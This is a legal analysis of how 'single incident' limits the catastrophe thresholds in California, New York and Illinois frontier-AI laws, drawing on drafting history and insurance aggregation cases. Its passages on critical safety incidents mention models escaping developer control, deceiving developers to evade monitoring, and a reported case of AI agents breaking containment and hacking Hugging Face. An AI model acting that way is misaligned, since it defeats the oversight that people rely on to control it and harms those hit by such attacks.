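# "Single incident" in AI catastrophe laws: when related harms can be added together

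## AI catastrophe thresholds and why counting incidents matters

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. All three set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm must arise "from a single incident". Suppose forty AI-enabled attacks kill two people each. The eighty deaths cross the threshold only if the attacks count as one incident. If each attack is counted separately, no number of attacks of that size would cross it. The same problem arises with property damage. Fifty thousand thefts of $25,000 add up to $1.25 billion, but that total matters only if the thefts count as one incident.

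None of the three laws defines "single incident". Insurance lawyers have long dealt with a similar question, because insurers and their customers regularly dispute whether a series of losses counts as one loss or several. In insurance law, "aggregation" means treating several losses or injuries as one when applying a limit, a deductible or a threshold.

### The definition the three states share

Three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical wording: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

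Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will materially contribute to harm above the threshold from a single incident by developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company that trains it is a frontier developer, and is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

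The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The forty attacks count under these laws only if they fit the list. Forty cyberattacks by a model that a criminal closely supervises probably do not fit, however many people die. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

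Only California's law is already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's law, signed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), takes effect on the same day as New York's, but large developers do not have to have a safety framework or hire independent auditors until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

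### What the count decides

How incidents are counted affects how much a developer must plan for, disclose and report. It does not decide whether victims get compensation. All three laws leave existing remedies alone, and New York's and Illinois's expressly create no new right to sue.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, what it does about the risk, and how it uses outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. No frontier developer, large or not, may make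 materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. These duties all concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If harms from separate attacks are not added together under that definition, a developer can leave out a danger that would only cause harm through separate small attacks and still comply in full.

It is less clear how much a developer would leave out in practice. A model that can run forty lethal attacks by itself can probably run one large attack, so the company has to assess the capability either way. How incidents are counted matters more for harms that are small by nature, such as fraud against individuals, where no single theft will approach $1 billion. A developer may also adopt a wider definition than the law's in its own framework. The state could then arguably penalise it for departing from that definition, since all three laws punish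 a large developer for breaking its own framework. The term may become more important in California, where *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on November 18.

For whistleblowers the count matters only in part. In California and Illinois a frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee, meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, for disclosing certain information to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the company's activities create a specific, substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the AI law. (California's whistleblower chapter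 applies its definition to all foundation models, a wider class than frontier models.)

An engineer might report that a model is helping many unconnected criminals with small attacks. To claim protection based on the danger, the engineer needs the harms to be added together, and the company may not have broken any rule that the engineer could report instead. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard helps somewhat, because a reasonable person could read the undefined phrase "single incident" broadly. In Illinois, the gap hardly matters for reports to government. The state's general Whistleblower Act, which the Illinois General Assembly amended in the same bill, already protects an employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. New York's act has no whistleblower section, a difference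 from California that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

How incidents are counted matters less for reporting than it may seem, because only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident requires harm above the catastrophe threshold. A frontier developer must report all four kinds to a state agency. The deadline is 15 days after discovery in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

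| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm that must have happened | Role of the "single incident" count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury; one person is enough | None |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Decisive |
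| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury; one person is enough | None |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None | Indirect: it bears on which future harms make the risk "catastrophic" |

If the model in the example of the forty attacks had escaped its developer's control and then carried them out, the first death would already be a reportable incident. So would a death resulting from theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Whether the attacks can be added together matters when a customer with ordinary access gets the model's help with one attack after another, for example with small batches of a chemical weapon. Nobody has stolen anything, the developer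 still has control, and the model has deceived no one, so the duty to report arises only if the attacks are counted together. The twenty-sixth attack would then trigger it by bringing the number of dead to 52.

A developer that learns that a critical safety incident is likely to kill or gravely injure someone very soon must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because this duty applies only if there is a critical safety incident, it would not apply during the first twenty-five attacks in the chemical weapon case, even on the reading that adds them together, yet a warning after one of these early attacks could save the most lives.

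One case suggests that the injury requirement may keep more events out of the reports than the counting rule does. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state considered the event below SB 53's reporting threshold. In everyday language that is a loss of control, but under the statute it counts as one only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. If the hack hurt nobody, it would not have been reportable as a loss of control, whether it was counted as one incident or several. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among California's unfinished tasks.

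The developer is the first to decide whether related harms count as one incident. Each state's reporting form must ask why the event qualifies, but a company that counts forty separate incidents, each below the threshold, has nothing to file. Members of the public can also send in reports, in California through the portal described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reports are exempt from public-records law, but outsiders will get anonymised summaries, which California's agency must produce every year from January 1, 2027. An attorney general who thinks a large developer wrongly failed to report can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in the other two states up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

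### Occurrence, limit and deductible

Many insurance policies count losses by occurrence. The limit, which is the most the insurer pays, and the deductible, which is the part of the loss the policyholder bears, usually apply to each occurrence. Whether several losses count as one occurrence depends on the policy's aggregating words, which state how losses must be connected to be added together. American courts often count occurrences by the number of causes behind the injuries, and sometimes by the number of injuries.

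Whether losses count as one occurrence or several can change an insurance payout by a large amount, up or down. Suppose a policy has a $10 million limit and a $1 million deductible, both per occurrence, and no annual cap. A company suffers twenty losses of $2 million each, $40 million in all. If they are one occurrence, the company bears the first $1 million and the insurer pays its $10 million limit. If they are twenty occurrences, the company bears the first $1 million of each loss and the insurer pays the rest, $20 million in total, so the company will argue for twenty occurrences.

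If each loss is instead $0.9 million, the total is $18 million. Counted as one occurrence, the losses leave $17 million after the deductible, and the insurer again pays $10 million. Counted as twenty occurrences, every loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing, so the same company, with the same policy, will now argue for one occurrence.

In general, for n equal losses of size x, a limit L and a deductible d, the insurer pays

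- min(L, nx − d) if the losses are one occurrence;
- n × min(L, x − d) if they are n occurrences,

with zero in place of any negative result. In this policy the two come out equal when each loss is $1.5 million. Below that figure the policyholder does at least as well with one occurrence, and above it better with twenty. An insurer can therefore find itself defending a broad reading of "occurrence" in one case and a narrow reading of the same word in the next.

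Adding harms together can make a catastrophe threshold easier to reach but never harder, because a total is never smaller than its largest part. The threshold therefore has no such turning point. If the attacks count together, they reach it when they leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in total, whereas if they count separately, a single attack must do so. A regulator that wants more reports will always argue for a single incident, and a developer that wants fewer duties will argue against it.

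Penalties are a partial exception. Suppose three attacks kill 60 people each, and a large developer reports none of them. Each attack crosses the threshold alone, so the developer might face three penalties if the attacks count as separate incidents, but only one if they count as a single incident. For attacks of that size, the developer would be the one asking the court to add them together.

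## What "single incident" says and how the wording was chosen

California's drafters tried three broader wordings before they settled on "a single incident". Each would have let at least some related attacks count together. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed the first in 2024 and signed the second in 2025. New York began with no incident limit and then adopted California's.

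| Text | Wording on related harms | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents" | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Definition of catastrophic risk |
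| SB 53, September 5, 2025, and as enacted | "a single incident" | Definition of catastrophic risk |
| New York's original RAISE Act, 2025 | No incident limit | – |
| New York's amended RAISE Act, March 2026 | "a single incident" | Definition of catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | No incident limit | – |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 | Single-incident limit restored | Catastrophe threshold |

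### "Related incidents" and "series" in SB 1047

SB 1047 dealt with "critical harm" rather than catastrophic risk. The text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
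- harm on the same scale from a model that autonomously does what would be a serious or violent felony;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Only the cyberattack entry dealt with counting. It covered attacks "occurring either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents".

The other entries probably allowed harms from several incidents to be added together, because they had no incident limit. On this reading, the extra words on cyberattacks probably only removed a doubt. A lawyer could argue instead that the other entries required one incident, since the drafters knew how to cover several and did so only for cyberattacks.

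By August the cyberattack entry had changed. In the copy archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the damage had to come from a model conducting, or giving precise instructions for, "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". Attacks in a series still counted together, but the bill did not define a series. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi summarized the money threshold as $500 million in damages "from related incidents", without limiting it to cyberattacks. Newsom vetoed the bill on other grounds, objecting that it picked out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

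### How SB 53 lost "scheme, or course of conduct"

SB 53 began in January 2025 as little more than a statement of intent. The July 8 version contained a full definition of catastrophic risk, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) set out for a hearing on July 16. The definition required the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability", and a separate list defined the dangerous capabilities.

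Under that wording, a campaign (a set of attacks by the same actor or group under one plan) would have counted as one scheme. The fifty thousand thefts of $25,000 would have crossed the $1 billion threshold if one group had planned them all. The forty attacks with two deaths each would have been added together, but the total of eighty would still have fallen short of the July 8 text's threshold of more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. The committee's amendments then lowered that threshold to more than 50.

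The words "scheme, or course of conduct" were dropped from the bill at some point between July 8 and September 5. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), requires "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", followed by a list of model conduct. The law as passed therefore has a lower victim threshold than the July 8 bill but a narrower rule on which victims can be added together. On a strict reading, neither version covers the forty attacks, because their combined total was below the July threshold and the September text doesn't allow them to be added together.

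The bill changed in many other ways during the same months. A second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on September 11, lists more than a dozen amendments made "to address opposition concerns". One is "narrowing and refining various definitions", and the committee's example is the merger of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The list does not mention the dropped words, and the rest of the analysis does not explain their removal.

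### New York and the later proposals

New York's original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", as SB 1047 had. It defined this as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to result from a weapon of the four listed types or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human committed it. The definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident so, read literally, it allowed harms involving the same model to be added together over time.

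The 2026 amendment replaced this with a definition almost identical to California's. A New York court could infer from the change that harms from separate incidents could previously be added together but no longer can. But the legislature replaced the whole definition, including the number of victims, which looks more like a decision to match California than a decision about whether to add harms together. Illinois adopted the same wording a few months later.

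The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act then took opposite approaches to the single-incident limit within two months. Federal wording could matter in California because the state's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then choose to report under the federal law instead. If Congress passed a reporting law without the incident limit and California designated it, a developer that chose to report under it would have to count harms by the federal rule.

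SB 53 gives no state agency an express power to define "single incident". The Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not that of "catastrophic risk", and it can only recommend changes. Unless the Legislature amends the act, the meaning of "single incident" will depend on how developers and the attorney general read it and, if they disagree, on a court.

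### Does the deletion exclude campaigns?

California courts draw inferences from words that lawmakers take out of a bill. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a California appeal court called the Legislature's rejection of a specific provision "most persuasive" support for the conclusion that the finished act does not include it. A developer would rely on this rule to argue that the July text included schemes and courses of conduct, the Legislature passed a text without them, and a court should not put them back.

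The drafters' earlier usage also helps the developer. If "incident" had always included a scheme, the other two terms in the July text would have been unnecessary. SB 1047 distinguished "a single incident" from "multiple related incidents", so its drafters evidently thought that related attacks could be more than one incident. SB 1047 is weaker evidence, because it was a different bill and never became law. The California Supreme Court wrote in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of what lawmakers intended.

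However, a court would start with the text of the act and turn to its drafting history only if the text were ambiguous. The undefined phrase "single incident" is probably ambiguous enough for the court to do so. The court would then have to decide why words were removed during drafting, and the record supports more than one answer.

The drafters may have dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" to narrow the law, since most of the other changes over the same period narrowed it. The July list included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted list covers only a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The July version also treated the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident in itself, while the enacted law requires that someone die or suffer injury.

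The drafters may also have dropped the old phrase because of the merger. Once they had moved the list of dangerous capabilities into the main definition, keeping the phrase would have given a "course of conduct" involving a model "engaging in conduct". An editor could have cut this clumsy repetition without thinking about campaigns. The committee's word "refining" would cover such a change.

The opponents' published arguments do not settle the question. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly about developer size, companies that modify someone else's model, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. In the passages that the committee reproduced in September, they do not object to adding related harms together. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, came closer by criticizing the definition of catastrophic risk,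 which it called "vague and overreaching", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 version. Its complaints were about the likelihood of harm and abstract risks such as loss of control. It also criticized the phrase "materially likely", which appears in neither the July 8 nor the September 5 definition, so it may have been writing about an older draft.

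Anthropic supported the bill and said the risks it covers could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". That sounds like one large event, at least for deaths. But the phrase is a summary in a lobbying letter, so it is weak evidence of what legislators meant.

Legislators had little time to notice the change. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the September 11 hearing that the bill had come back because it had been substantially amended on the Assembly floor after the July hearing. She limited testimony to two witnesses a side. The Assembly passed the bill the next day (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A member who relied on the committee's summary would not have learned that two of the three counting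 terms had been removed.

The act's findings can support either a broad or a narrow reading of "single incident". The Legislature wanted reports to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a campaign in progress is an ongoing risk. But it also called for "targeted interventions" and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The deletion is decent evidence against counting attacks together only because they belong to one plan. It is much weaker evidence of how large one incident can be. When members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on several Tokyo subway trains one morning in 1995, people called it one attack without relying on the idea of a "scheme". A regulator could accept that the Legislature removed schemes and still argue that a coordinated strike on forty targets in an hour is a single incident. That argument is much harder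 to make for forty attacks spread over a year.

### Deaths, plurals and "arising from"

The definition's punctuation creates another problem. The definition lists casualties first and property damage second, and "arising from a single incident" comes directly after "property". Someone who wanted to add up deaths could argue that the single-incident limit applies only to property damage. On that reading, the forty attacks would cross the threshold with eighty deaths, whether or not they were one incident.

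The argument has some support in the last-antecedent rule, under which a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982) to a statute that listed several kinds of action against police officers, ending with "transfer for purposes of punishment". It held that "for purposes of punishment" qualified only "transfer", and noted that a comma before the phrase would have suggested that it qualified the whole list. SB 53 also has no comma before "arising from".

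The rule does not hold when a phrase applies just as naturally to everything before it, as this one does. "Arising from a single incident" also introduces the list of model conduct. If the phrase did not apply to deaths, a death would not need any link to a weapon, a cyberattack, a crime or an escape. Fifty-one deaths from bad medical advice could be a catastrophe, while murder, assault and nuclear weapons would count only for the property damage they caused. No legislature is likely to have meant that. The committee also read the phrase as covering both kinds of harm. Its September analysis lists the deaths and the property damage separately, then adds that "such harm must arise from a single incident". But the same passage still describes the damage as being to "rights in money or property", a phrase the September 5 text had dropped, so the committee was not tracking every word, and its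 analysis is weaker evidence than the structure of the definition.

A second argument for a larger total relies on the general rules for reading statutes, but it is weak because the definition says "a single incident" rather than "an incident". California's codes and New York's General Construction Law provide that the singular includes the plural, and Illinois's Statute on Statutes provides that singular words may extend to several things. These rules could reasonably support reading "an incident" as "incidents". However, all three states make an exception where the context or the legislature's purpose indicates otherwise, and "single" is a very clear indication, since a plural reading would make the word redundant.

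The plural rule can still apply to the rest of the sentence, so "a frontier model" can include several models, and a single incident can involve more than one act on the list. The word "single" limits the number of incidents but not how large an incident can be.

The remaining phrase, "arising from", links the incident to the harm. California courts have read similar words very differently depending on the setting. In *Acceptance Insurance v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), an appeal court held that "arising out of" in an insurance policy requires only a minimal causal connection. In *Park v. Board of Trustees of California State University* (2017), the state's Supreme Court read "arising from" more strictly in a statute that lets defendants challenge lawsuits over protected speech. Under that reading, the protected act must itself be the wrong the claimant complains of, not just something that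 led to the dispute.

Suppose a release of poison kills 30 people at once, and 25 other patients die that night because the hospitals are full. All 55 deaths arise from the release under the looser test, but under the stricter test a developer could argue that only the first 30 do, which would be too few to meet the threshold.

The looser test might cover some of the harms that the missing word "scheme" would have covered. If a model steals a bank's customer records in one intrusion and criminals then use them for thousands of thefts, each theft is a separate event, but every loss has a causal connection to the intrusion. A regulator could treat the intrusion as the single incident and count all the losses as arising from it. This works only where one earlier event made the later harms possible, so the harms from forty attacks that share a plan but do not depend on any common event could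 not be added together this way.

### Three things the "incident" could be

In the bank example, the incident is the intrusion behind the thefts rather than each theft. Many other cases could also be counted by an earlier event, because the definition does not specify which event is the "incident". It could be the harmful attack, the model's act of assistance or misconduct, or the developer's release of the model.

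The table below applies each reading to four versions of the forty attacks. In every version, one developer releases the model once, and each attack kills two people, for a total of eighty deaths.

| What happened | Incident = the attack | Incident = the model's act | Incident = the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps one person make a chemical weapon in one session, and the person releases it on forty occasions | 40 incidents, threshold not met | 1 incident, threshold met | 1 incident, threshold met |
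| The same person comes back for new help before each attack | 40 incidents, not met | 40 incidents, not met | 1 incident, met |
| Forty strangers each get help with one attack | 40 incidents, not met | 40 incidents, not met | 1 incident, met |
| The model escapes its developer's control and then carries out all forty attacks | 40 incidents, not met | 1 incident (the escape), met | 1 incident, met |

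Treating the release as the incident fits the text least well of the possible readings. The definition covers the developer's conduct separately, by requiring that its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model materially contribute to the harm. The incident comes later in the sentence and has to involve the model doing something. If the release were the incident, "single" would exclude almost nothing, since nearly every harm from a released model goes back to its release. This reading would also make the enacted text broader than the July version, which required a common scheme or course of conduct. In New York, it would nearly restore the running total for each model that the amendment removed.

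The choice between counting the attack and counting the model's act is harder to decide. When a model commits a cyberattack, murder or theft without oversight, the two are often the same event, in which case it doesn't matter which one a court counts. They are separate events when the model only helps, or when it escapes first and does harm later.

The word "involving" supports reading the incident as the attack, because an incident that involves a model giving expert help sounds like something larger than the help itself. The committee's paraphrase, an incident "in which" a model does one of the listed things, has the same implication. The list gives some support to reading the incident as the model's act, because all three entries describe what the model does, not what a human attacker does with its help. The entry on weapons covers assistance with "the creation or release" of a weapon.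 If a model helps to create one batch of poison, the creation is a single event however many times someone later releases the poison.

Counting by the model's act gives an awkward result in the first two rows of the table. The attacker, the plan and the deaths are the same in both, but the threshold is met only if the attacker got all the help in one sitting. A court that disliked this could treat all of one user's requests as a single act of assistance, but that would be close to asking whether the requests formed a course of conduct, the words the Legislature deleted.

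Other parts of the act give only faint clues. A critical safety incident report must include "the date" of the incident, which fits a one-day attack better than a months-long campaign. But under the plural rule, "date" could also mean "dates", and the 24-hour warning duty covers an incident that "poses an imminent risk", so the Legislature evidently expected some incidents to still be under way when the developer discovers them. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". There, "incident" refers to the harm itself, not to the attack, the model's act or the release.

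## Counting by cause and counting by effect in American insurance law

Since at least 1891, judges in insurance cases have had to choose whether to count the injuries, the acts that led to them, or an earlier decision. Many policies leave the choice open by defining an occurrence as an "accident", "event" or "happening". As the Illinois Supreme Court observed in *Nicor v. Associated Electric and Gas* (2006), what seems like one accident to the person who caused it may seem like several to the people it harmed. American courts use two main tests to decide what to count.

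- Under the effect test, the number of occurrences is the number of injuries or injured people.
- Under the cause test, it is the number of causes behind the injuries. All the harm from one continuous, uninterrupted cause is one occurrence.

The *Nicor* opinion gives the example of a driver who looks away to change the radio station and hits three parked cars in a row. This counts as three occurrences under the effect test, because three owners suffered damage, but as one under the cause test, because the same lapse damaged all three cars in an unbroken sequence. If repairs cost $8,000 per car and the driver's policy pays up to $10,000 per occurrence with no deductible, the insurer pays $24,000 under the effect test but only $10,000 under the cause test.

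In the Washington State case *Truck Ins. Exch. v. Rohde* (1956), a driver on the wrong side of the road hit three oncoming motorcycles. The trial judge counted three accidents, but the appellate court counted one.

### Why most courts count causes

The best-known decision applying the effect test came from the English Court of Appeal, which held in 1891 that each passenger hurt in a tram mishap had suffered a separate accident. It reasoned that the tram company had bought the policy to protect itself against claims. In *Johnson Corp. v. Indem. Ins. Co.* (1959), Chief Judge Conway discussed this approach alongside American decisions that had rejected it. In one, a truck hit a freight train and damaged 16 railroad cars and their contents. The claims totaled $30,000, and the policy paid up to $5,000 per accident. A federal appeals court counted one accident because people use "accident" to mean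 the event, however many people or things it affects. It added that insurers set premiums according to how much they might have to pay, and could not do so if the total depended on the number of claimants.

The effect test also leaves unclear what to count. If poisoned feed kills a farmer's herd, a court could count one occurrence for the farmer or one for each animal. Only a small minority of American courts use the test, according to *The Law of Describing Accidents* (Murray 2009), a student note in the *Yale Law Journal*.

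Under the cause test, the court faces the harder question of which cause to count, because every injury has a chain of causes behind it. Murray's example is an importer of animal medicines who keeps the warehouse lights off to save electricity. Working in the dark, the importer sends the wrong drug to each of twelve dealers. Each dealer supplies ten farmers, whose animals die.

| What the court counts | Number of occurrences |
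|---|---|
| The policy of keeping the lights off | 1 |
| The wrong shipments | 12 |
| The farmers who lost animals | 120 |

The first two rows use versions of the cause test, and only the last uses the effect test. In the first version, a court looks for the proximate cause, the one it considers close and important enough to hold someone responsible for. In the second, it looks for the act that made the policyholder liable. Keeping the lights off harms nobody until a wrong drug is shipped, so under this version each shipment counts separately.

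Courts have split in this way over discrimination by employers. In 1982 a federal appeals court treated a company's discriminatory employment policies as one occurrence, although they had injured many women over a long period. In 2000 an Illinois appeals court counted each discriminatory hiring decision by a railroad's employee as a separate occurrence, rejecting the railroad's argument that its only relevant act was delegating hiring to him.

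### California: thefts under one scheme

The leading California case on property insurance concerns many small thefts. Between February 1991 and January 1992, tanker drivers stole about 2.5 million gallons of diesel from EOTT Energy. A driver would pump part of a load, disable the fuel meter, fill the rest of the truck and then turn the meter back on. The 653 thefts cost EOTT $1.5 million, or about $2,300 each.

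EOTT's property policy had a $100,000 deductible per occurrence but did not define "occurrence" in the part that covered theft. It provided that "all claims for loss, damage or expense arising out of any one occurrence" would be adjusted as one claim. The trial judge counted 653 occurrences, even assuming the drivers were following a plan. Each theft was far below the deductible, so the insurer owed nothing.

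The California Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* (1996). Justice Croskey reasoned that because the policy allowed for several claims to arise from one occurrence, a buyer could reasonably expect claims with the same or a related cause to count as one loss. If EOTT, the policyholder, could prove that an organized, systematic scheme was the proximate cause of its losses, there would be one occurrence and one deductible. This gave EOTT a chance to recover about $1.4 million. The court did not decide whether a scheme existed and sent that question back for trial, noting that the insurer's own investigator had reported clear signs of a conspiracy among the trucking companies.

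Repeated acts by one person are not necessarily a scheme in this sense. In *B.H.D., Inc. v. Nippon Ins. Co.* (1996), a person posing as a customer stole from a jewelry store on many visits over three months. The $10,000 deductible applied to each claim "separately occurring", and no single visit cost the store that much, so the store recovered nothing. In 2001, a federal appeals court applying California law counted four occurrences when one man, apparently angry about rulings against him, set fire to four courthouses, three of them on the same day. Both decisions relied partly on policy wording that differed from EOTT's, and in neither case was there evidence of an overall plan.

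California's rule has since narrowed. In *Apex Solutions, Inc. v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Company, Inc.* (2024), the California Court of Appeal considered a raid on a cannabis business in Oakland during the unrest after George Floyd's murder. Burglars emptied one vault between 1:45 and 2:17 a.m., and intruders reached a second at 2:57. The policy paid up to $600,000 per occurrence for stolen inventory. The business claimed for two occurrences, arguing that two separate groups had broken in.

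The court counted one, which saved the insurer $600,000. It held that the same people did not have to have opened both vaults, as long as those who did were working together. The insurer had also argued that the single cause was the breakdown of civil order. The court rejected that cause as too broad and added that the cause of loss must be "so closely linked in time and space" that an average person would see a single event.

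This limit is hard to reconcile with *EOTT*, which the court said it was following. Few people would describe the 653 thefts in *EOTT*, which took place over eleven months, as closely linked in time. A policyholder with a similar loss would now have to argue that the limit applies to the plan behind the thefts rather than the thefts themselves.

### New York: two walls in one storm

New York has its own default rule, the unfortunate-event test, which dates from *Johnson*. A contractor extending subway platforms in Manhattan had dug a trench along Fourth Avenue and built a temporary cinder-block wall in front of each of two adjoining buildings. On August 26, 1947, a storm dropped 3.52 inches of rain and flooded the trench. The first wall gave way at 5:10 p.m. and the second at 6:00, and each collapse flooded the basement behind it.

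The contractor's policy paid up to $50,000 for "each accident" and $100,000 in total. The insurer paid $50,000, arguing that the unprecedented rain was the single cause of all the damage. New York's highest court counted two accidents, so the insurer owed another $19,939.

Conway asked whether there had been one unfortunate event, in the ordinary sense of the word, because that came closest to what an average person expects when buying insurance. He rejected both the effect test and a search for a single negligent act. He stressed that the court was interpreting an insurance policy, not a statute. The rain had done no harm until the walls broke, he reasoned, and the first collapse did not cause the second and, if anything, should have relieved the pressure on the other wall. If the walls had been on sites several blocks apart, he added, nobody could have disputed that there were two accidents.

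Judge Van Voorhis dissented because he considered the deluge a single event, like an explosion. The contractor's lawyer had conceded that one explosion knocking down both walls would have been one accident. Van Voorhis warned that a court could find something like the two collapses whenever more than one person suffered damage, so the majority's test would give the same answers as the effect test.

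In its modern form, the test considers how close the injuries were in time and place and whether they belong to one uninterrupted causal chain. Even a gap of minutes can produce separate occurrences. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a truck whose dump box hit an overpass and fell onto the highway. One vehicle struck the box between thirty seconds and five minutes later, and another struck it within twenty minutes after that. The insurer argued that this was one accident, but the Second Circuit agreed with the drivers that there were three.

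The time between losses does not explain all the differences between the states. The two walls fell 50 minutes apart and counted as two occurrences, while the Oakland vaults were burgled 40 minutes apart and the burglaries counted as one. The burglars shared a plan, whereas the walls had only the weather in common, and the builder might have put them up at different times with different crews.

### Illinois: repeated acts and a continuing failure

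In *Nicor*, the cause test worked against a policyholder with a very large total loss. From 1961 the gas company replaced old meter regulators that contained mercury. The work was normally safe, but occasionally a worker tipped a regulator and spilled mercury in a customer's home. When the problem became known in 2000, Nicor had about 200,000 homes inspected, found contamination in 1,070, and spent roughly $90 million on the investigation and cleanup.

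The dispute between Nicor and a group of London insurers concerned 195 homes. The insurers' earlier policies defined an occurrence as one happening or a "series of happenings" that resulted from a single event. Later policies covered an accident, an event or repeated exposure to harmful conditions, and treated all damage from substantially the same conditions as one occurrence. The deductible was at least $100,000 per occurrence, which was more than the cost for any single home. The trial judge found one occurrence, reasoning that Nicor had consistently failed to remove the regulators safely, and ordered the insurers to pay $10.28 million. The Illinois Supreme Court found 195 occurrences, so the insurers paid nothing.

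The court adopted a rule that each loss is a separate occurrence if it results from "a separate and intervening human act". No company-wide procedure at Nicor caused the spills. One technician had reportedly tripped, others had been careless, and in some homes technicians had to remove the meter at an angle. The spills happened over 17 years and involved both Nicor's employees and its subcontractors. By contrast, the court accepted that defrauding many customers through one sales campaign can be a single occurrence.

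That rule works less well when the policyholder does nothing between one injury and the next, as in *Addison v. Fay* (2009). Two boys, aged 14 and 15, died after becoming trapped in wet sand and clay at an excavation pit. Investigators concluded that one had tried to jump across the water and the other had probably got stuck while trying to help him. The landowner's policy defined an occurrence as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure" to much the same harmful conditions. It paid up to $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total.

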